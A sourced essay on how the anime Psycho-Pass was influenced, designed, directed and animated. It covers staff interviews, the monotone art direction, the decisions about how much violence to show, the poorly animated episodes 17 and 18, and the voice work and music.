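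On this evidence, "cyberpunk" is the critics' label, though most of these remarks survive only in translation or summary, and someone on the staff may well have used the word elsewhere. The label is reasonable, since Gibson's name comes up in the series and Shiotani named two of the films that people most often associate with the genre. It fits some parts of the setting better than others. Most of Sibyl's Tokyo is clean and orderly, but Nakamura observes that holograms cover the city with pleasant scenery and that the places they don't reach look dark and rusty. The decay typical of cyberpunk is mostly in those places, where the writers also set many of the crimes.

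### How far to trust the lists

Shiotani is the only source for ten of the fourteen entries in the table. He gave his Seattle list very soon after the broadcast, but the others came almost three years later or more, when he had also worked on a second series and a film. His 2016 list is the longest, with nine titles. Otaku News had asked about the main influences on *Psycho-Pass* without limiting the question to the first series, so some of the added titles may be influences on the sequels instead.

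The audiences also matter, because Shiotani gave all three lists to English-speaking fans or interviewers, for whom Hollywood films were an obvious common reference. Osmond's interview appeared on the blog of Anime Limited, the British distributor, which also arranged the Otaku News interview to promote the film's release. Only Urobuchi's remark about Dick comes from an interview for Japanese readers. The lists have some support from the time of production, since Motohiro told *Weekly Playboy* in October 2012 that staff meetings were full of talk about weapons and movies, but Loo's summary of that interview doesn't include their titles.

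None of the makers ranked the influences, but others have. One widely read online summary calls *Blade Runner* the most notable influence in its introduction and says the same of *L.A. Confidential* further down. *Minority Report* has a better claim than either, since Shiotani brought it up before anyone had asked him a question and named it on all three occasions. Motohiro told *Weekly Playboy* that he had watched the first series of the crime caper *Lupin III* with wonder at primary school, and he joked that he wanted to give today's children a trauma that would last all their lives. The online summary wrongly attributes this memory to Shiotani and traces the psychological themes to it, but Motohiro was talking about the effect on viewers, not a source for the story.

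A reply under Clements's article, which cites his book *Anime: A History* and is presumably his own, warns that things directors say when they are trying to sell films "do not necessarily tally with objective reality or academic rigour". It concerns a remark Shiotani made about the 2015 film. He had said that a military re-enactment company told him films hardly ever show the wounded getting treatment, and a reader objected that European and Soviet films do.

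That was a claim to originality, which a director has an obvious reason to exaggerate. Admitting that people might mistake the series for *Blade Runner* is less flattering and therefore easier to believe, although comparison with a classic is also good publicity. Shiotani told Osmond that the series was in a way an "accumulation of things that we love", so the influences the makers named may include favourites they didn't actually use.

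## How the series was designed, directed and animated

### Motohiro's two rules

Motohiro banned the word "moe" from staff meetings, and early in the work he told Shiotani to make only what could also be filmed in live action. Loo reports that Motohiro explained the ban in the *Weekly Playboy* interview, saying the staff wanted to counter current trends in anime and adding with a laugh that the result could only be a "strikeout or a home run". The website J!-ENT published a press session with Motohiro, Shiotani and Wada in May 2013, and later accounts of that session report the live-action rule.

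*The Pet Girl of Sakurasou*, a school romance that aired in the same months, is an example of what the staff wanted to avoid. Its director, Atsuko Ishizuka, shared the Seattle panel with them. In Loveridge's transcript, she recalls that she had no idea what moe was when she got the job, and that the producers spent much of the production explaining the vocabulary to her. Her main goal was to make the heroine look really cute, and she put a rainbow gradient across the backgrounds.

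When an audience member asked how the staff had made *Psycho-Pass* "anti-moe", Shiotani said that, as an extreme example, they had Kogami take off all his clothes but did not have Akane undress.

Some later accounts turn the producers' warning about losing female viewers into a warning about gore. In Loo's version, the producers were instead worried that the series lacked certain elements, which Loo does not name.

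Shiotani and Motohiro had wanted to pack the show with testosterone, but by March 2013 Shiotani thought the viewers who supported it most seemed to be female, though he said he had no statistics. Shiotani had also wanted to be "anti-BL", but Motohiro said that fans of boys' love (BL), fiction about romance between male characters, had become attached to the show. Shiotani thought the fights between men had stirred viewers' imaginations in a way nobody intended. According to the J!-ENT session, the staff had chosen to focus on friendships rather than romances.

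These are impressions, but they are fairly believable because both men admitted they had not planned the outcome. The producers seem to have been wrong about the audience, but they may have been right that women would want something besides guns and detectives, since the rivalry between Kogami and Makishima apparently provided it by accident.

The series still has cute elements despite the ban. Nakamura argues that the cute look of Candy, Akane's jellyfish assistant, can disguise its control over her body and mind. Cuteness in the story mostly belongs to Sibyl, which opposes moe more sharply than leaving it out would. The committee was less strict about merchandise. Some Blu-ray discs came with *Chimi Chara Psycho-Pass*, a game that Nitroplus staff developed with Production I.G, featuring small, big-headed versions of the characters.

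The live-action rule suited Motohiro, who had spent his career in live action, better than it suited his colleagues. Shiotani told Otaku News that he admired older works like *Ghost in the Shell* partly for action scenes "you could only do in anime". Urobuchi told *Weekly Playboy* that anime let him create characters without considering how an actor might perform them.

The finished series follows the rule in spirit. Much of it shows people in suits talking, driving and searching buildings, which any television crew could film. In live action, the holograms and transforming guns would need expensive effects, but hardly more expensive than those in the Hollywood films Shiotani named as influences.

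### The world before the characters

Listening to Ishizuka, Shiotani realised that her backgrounds were there to make a character look cute, whereas in *Psycho-Pass* the world came first and "the characters are almost being played by the world". The staff avoided colours that stood out too much, so that everything would look as if it belonged to the same place.

This order left a problem because the world was grim. Shiotani called the show grotesque and gory, and said he had wanted to make sure it didn't go too far once the characters were added. After meetings with the producer, the team put together a package and approached Akira Amano, a popular artist from the boys' manga magazine *Shonen Jump*. Shiotani said Amano's designs made the characters palatable and relatable and balanced the atmosphere. Using an artist to make the series easier to watch was a surprisingly commercial decision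 compared with the talk of home runs and strikeouts.

Binge Senpai's *Updates on Autumn noitaminA Anime 'Psycho-Pass'* lists Amano for the original character design and Kyoji Asano for the anime character design. The original designer decides what the characters look like, and the anime designer turns those drawings into models that a large team of animators can copy from every angle. Asano had been general animation director of *Guilty Crown*, an earlier Noitamina series. That job involves correcting other people's drawings so that the characters stay consistent, which is good preparation for designing characters that others must draw.

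Motohiro chose monotone as the motif for the whole series, and Shiotani worked out how to show it. Nakamura takes this from the production committee's 2013 book, in which Shiotani explains that he deliberately set most scenes at night, in the evening or before dawn. When the sky is visible, it is often cloudy or dark and hardly ever clear blue. Koji Eto was the art director and Emiko Ueno the colour designer.

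The motif extends to the cast. All the main police characters except Shion Karanomori, the team's analyst, wear black suits and have black or brown hair. Nakamura points out that this is relatively rare, because anime usually relies on distinctive clothes and hair to make characters easy to recognise at once. The officers look like people who work for the same institution, but viewers have to tell them apart by face, build and voice.

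The restraint also made the remaining colours stand out more. Shiotani told Osmond that red suggests passion or aggression to an audience and that blue is cool or cold. The Dominator glows bright blue whenever an officer holds it, and Nakamura identifies blue-green as the series' colour motif, so "monotone" was a guiding idea and not a ban on colour. Against black suits and grey skies, the Sibyl System's coloured readings and glowing weapons are often the brightest things on the screen. The makers did not say they planned this effect, but it follows from their choices.

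Rebecca Silverman, who reviewed the series for Anime News Network while it was streaming, complained that the low lighting made the action hard to follow.

Shiotani told Otaku News that the studio pays for each picture in hand-drawn animation, so drawing more costs more. He told Osmond that computers handle fast action very well, but drawing by hand is better for a crease in clothing or a very slight change of expression. *Psycho-Pass* combines hand-drawn characters with computer graphics, which had a separate director, Atsushi Sato.

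### How much violence to show

Motohiro told the J!-ENT session that the team wanted to make an "artistic series that just happened to have some violence included in it", not a violent series. Urobuchi wrote brutal scenes, and the directors decided how much of them to show. Shiotani told him to "just let us deal with it".

The team kept some of the violence off screen, but when a leading character was involved, they developed the moment so that viewers would remember it. The murder of Akane's friend Yuki in episode 11 fits that description, since the point of the scene is that Akane has to watch, though the makers don't mention it in their account. Shiotani told the Seattle audience that the novel was even gorier.

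The team had to remake scenes twice because Fuji TV, the broadcaster, complained that they had gone "overboard". The accounts of the session do not identify the scenes or describe what changed. Twice is not often for 22 episodes that include dismembered bodies and exploding suspects, so either the station was tolerant or the directors had a good idea of what it would accept.

Motohiro joked about giving young viewers a lifelong trauma when the *Weekly Playboy* interviewer asked if he would show the series to his sixth-grade son. He admitted that it might be too much for the boy, and Urobuchi added that it was heavy on psychological brutality. They seem to have worried less about the blood than about how the story might affect a child psychologically.

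In 2014, Fuji TV repeated the series as eleven one-hour instalments with some new scenes. The broadcaster withdrew the fourth instalment because it resembled a recent murder. Shiotani apologised to viewers on Twitter, while the American distributor, Funimation, streamed the instalment anyway. When Kemps asked Urobuchi about the cancellation that September, he said he was not too concerned and did not feel he should avoid writing or showing such things for fear of copycats, because tragedies of this kind are always possible.

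As director, Shiotani was apologising to people who had expected to see the programme, while Urobuchi, as writer, was defending the freedom to write it. Urobuchi's answer does not really address the broadcaster's decision, since a station can spare a bereaved family's feelings without believing that fiction causes murder.

### The trouble with episodes 17 and 18

Shiotani came to the series straight from *Blood-C: The Last Dark*. According to accounts of the J!-ENT session, he worked on the film before *Psycho-Pass*, but he had been helping to plan the series since at least early 2011. He probably meant that he could give the series his full attention only after finishing the film. This schedule left him little time to rest or build up a reserve of finished episodes.

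Episode 16, the confrontation at Nona Tower, was the most challenging episode to make and, according to the makers, the most popular. The team was "out of stamina" after it, and an outside team made the next two episodes.

Episode 18 had the most visible problems. Shiotani apologised for its quality before it aired in February 2013. The Fandom Post's *Psycho-Pass Episode #18 Anime Review* (2013) blamed a hurried schedule and reported that the characters did not match their designs for almost the whole episode. Some faces were so distorted that the reviewer laughed out loud, which the reviewer called "devastating" in an emotional scene.

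*Psycho-Pass – 18*, a post on the blog Lost in Anime, listed more specific faults. Clothes disappeared and reappeared, the Dominator's visual effects were missing, and a conversation between Kogami and Masaoka looked ghastly. A reader added that voices did not always match mouths and that one character jumped between positions with no drawings in between. Most of these are signs of unfinished work rather than poor design. The blogger had heard that the director apologised for showing an "unfinished" episode, and thought a missed deadline was the most likely cause but did not rule out a lack of money.

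The bad drawing did more harm because the episode has little spectacle and depends on conversations, as Ginoza asks his father for advice and Kogami prepares to leave the police. These scenes need the slight expressions that Shiotani considered the strength of drawing by hand. The monotone designs may have made the problem worse, because when several men wear the same black suit, their faces are one of the few ways to tell them apart. Both reviewers still admired the script, and The Fandom Post gave the episode an A on the understanding that the studio would fix it.

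Episode 17 drew fewer complaints, although another reader of the blog thought the animation had been somewhat off for two or three episodes. The producer responsible for the faulty episode said he had expected problems and had tried to make it as good as he could. Urobuchi supported Shiotani on Twitter.

The regular team returned for episode 19 and stayed until the end. It also remade episodes 17 and 18 for the discs, as Shiotani had promised before the broadcast. Toho released the last disc volume on 26 July 2013, so the team had about five months at most for the remake, and it was still finishing the series for part of that time.

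Shiotani's later comments to Osmond suggest why the staff who took over when the regular team was exhausted did so badly. He estimated that Japan had about 4,000 animators, of whom about 200 were really talented, and said everyone was fighting over those 200. A studio looking for help mid-season is unlikely to find many of them free. He also said that a film must be impeccable in every frame, whereas the makers of a television series have to prioritize. It made sense to concentrate the team's effort on episode 16, but the schedule left no time to recover afterwards.

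### Voices, songs and the audience

The actors often recorded before there was much animation to see. During the Seattle panel, Motohiro, whose own films use a lot of improvisation, asked Shiotani whether voice actors could ad-lib. Shiotani said they absolutely could, because the cast was working from storyboards and there were few pictures to constrain them. He had encouraged one actor in particular to improvise. The transcript calls him "Sekai", presumably a mishearing of Tomokazu Seki, who plays Kogami.

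Working this way gave the actors some influence over their characters, which Motohiro had expected. He told *Weekly Playboy* that the animators and voice cast of an anime help the writer create its characters. Other staff could also add small touches. In Tokyo Otaku Mode's *Cast Members Share the Inside Scoop at Commemorative Event for "Psycho-Pass"*, Seki explains that Kogami has good handwriting because he used to belong to the elite, and that a staff member with beautiful handwriting wrote for him.

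Shiotani supervised the recording sessions, which were full of screams and death rattles. He told Osmond that he prepared by listening to a happy tune on the six-and-a-half-minute trip from the station to the studio. He also relied on the cheerful pop group Momoiro Clover Z to restore his mood while he was "killing people".

Yugo Kanno composed the score. Shiotani recalled in the interview that Otaku USA Magazine translated that the staff struggled to find an opening song that suited the series until somebody passed along music by the rock band Ling Tosite Sigure. The group Egoist, which had debuted on *Guilty Crown*, performed the ending song. Shiotani had them record three versions so that he could choose one to match each episode's ending.

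Some episodes ran so long that even this was not enough. To avoid cutting scenes, the team dropped the ending song or replaced it with an instrumental version. This concerned the songs' producers, and Motohiro and Shiotani had to talk it over with them. Sony Music was one of the series' owners, so dropping a song was a commercial decision as well as an artistic one.

New episodes also had a weekly public screening at the Noitamina Shop and Cafe in Tokyo. Shiotani found these among the most exciting and nerve-racking parts of the job. He said that directors can read reactions online but rarely get to watch their own programme with viewers, and that seeing the fans' high expectations in person motivated the staff. The early screenings drew so few people that Akitoshi Mori, a Fuji TV producer, was worried, but more than a thousand people queued for about seventy places at the last episode.
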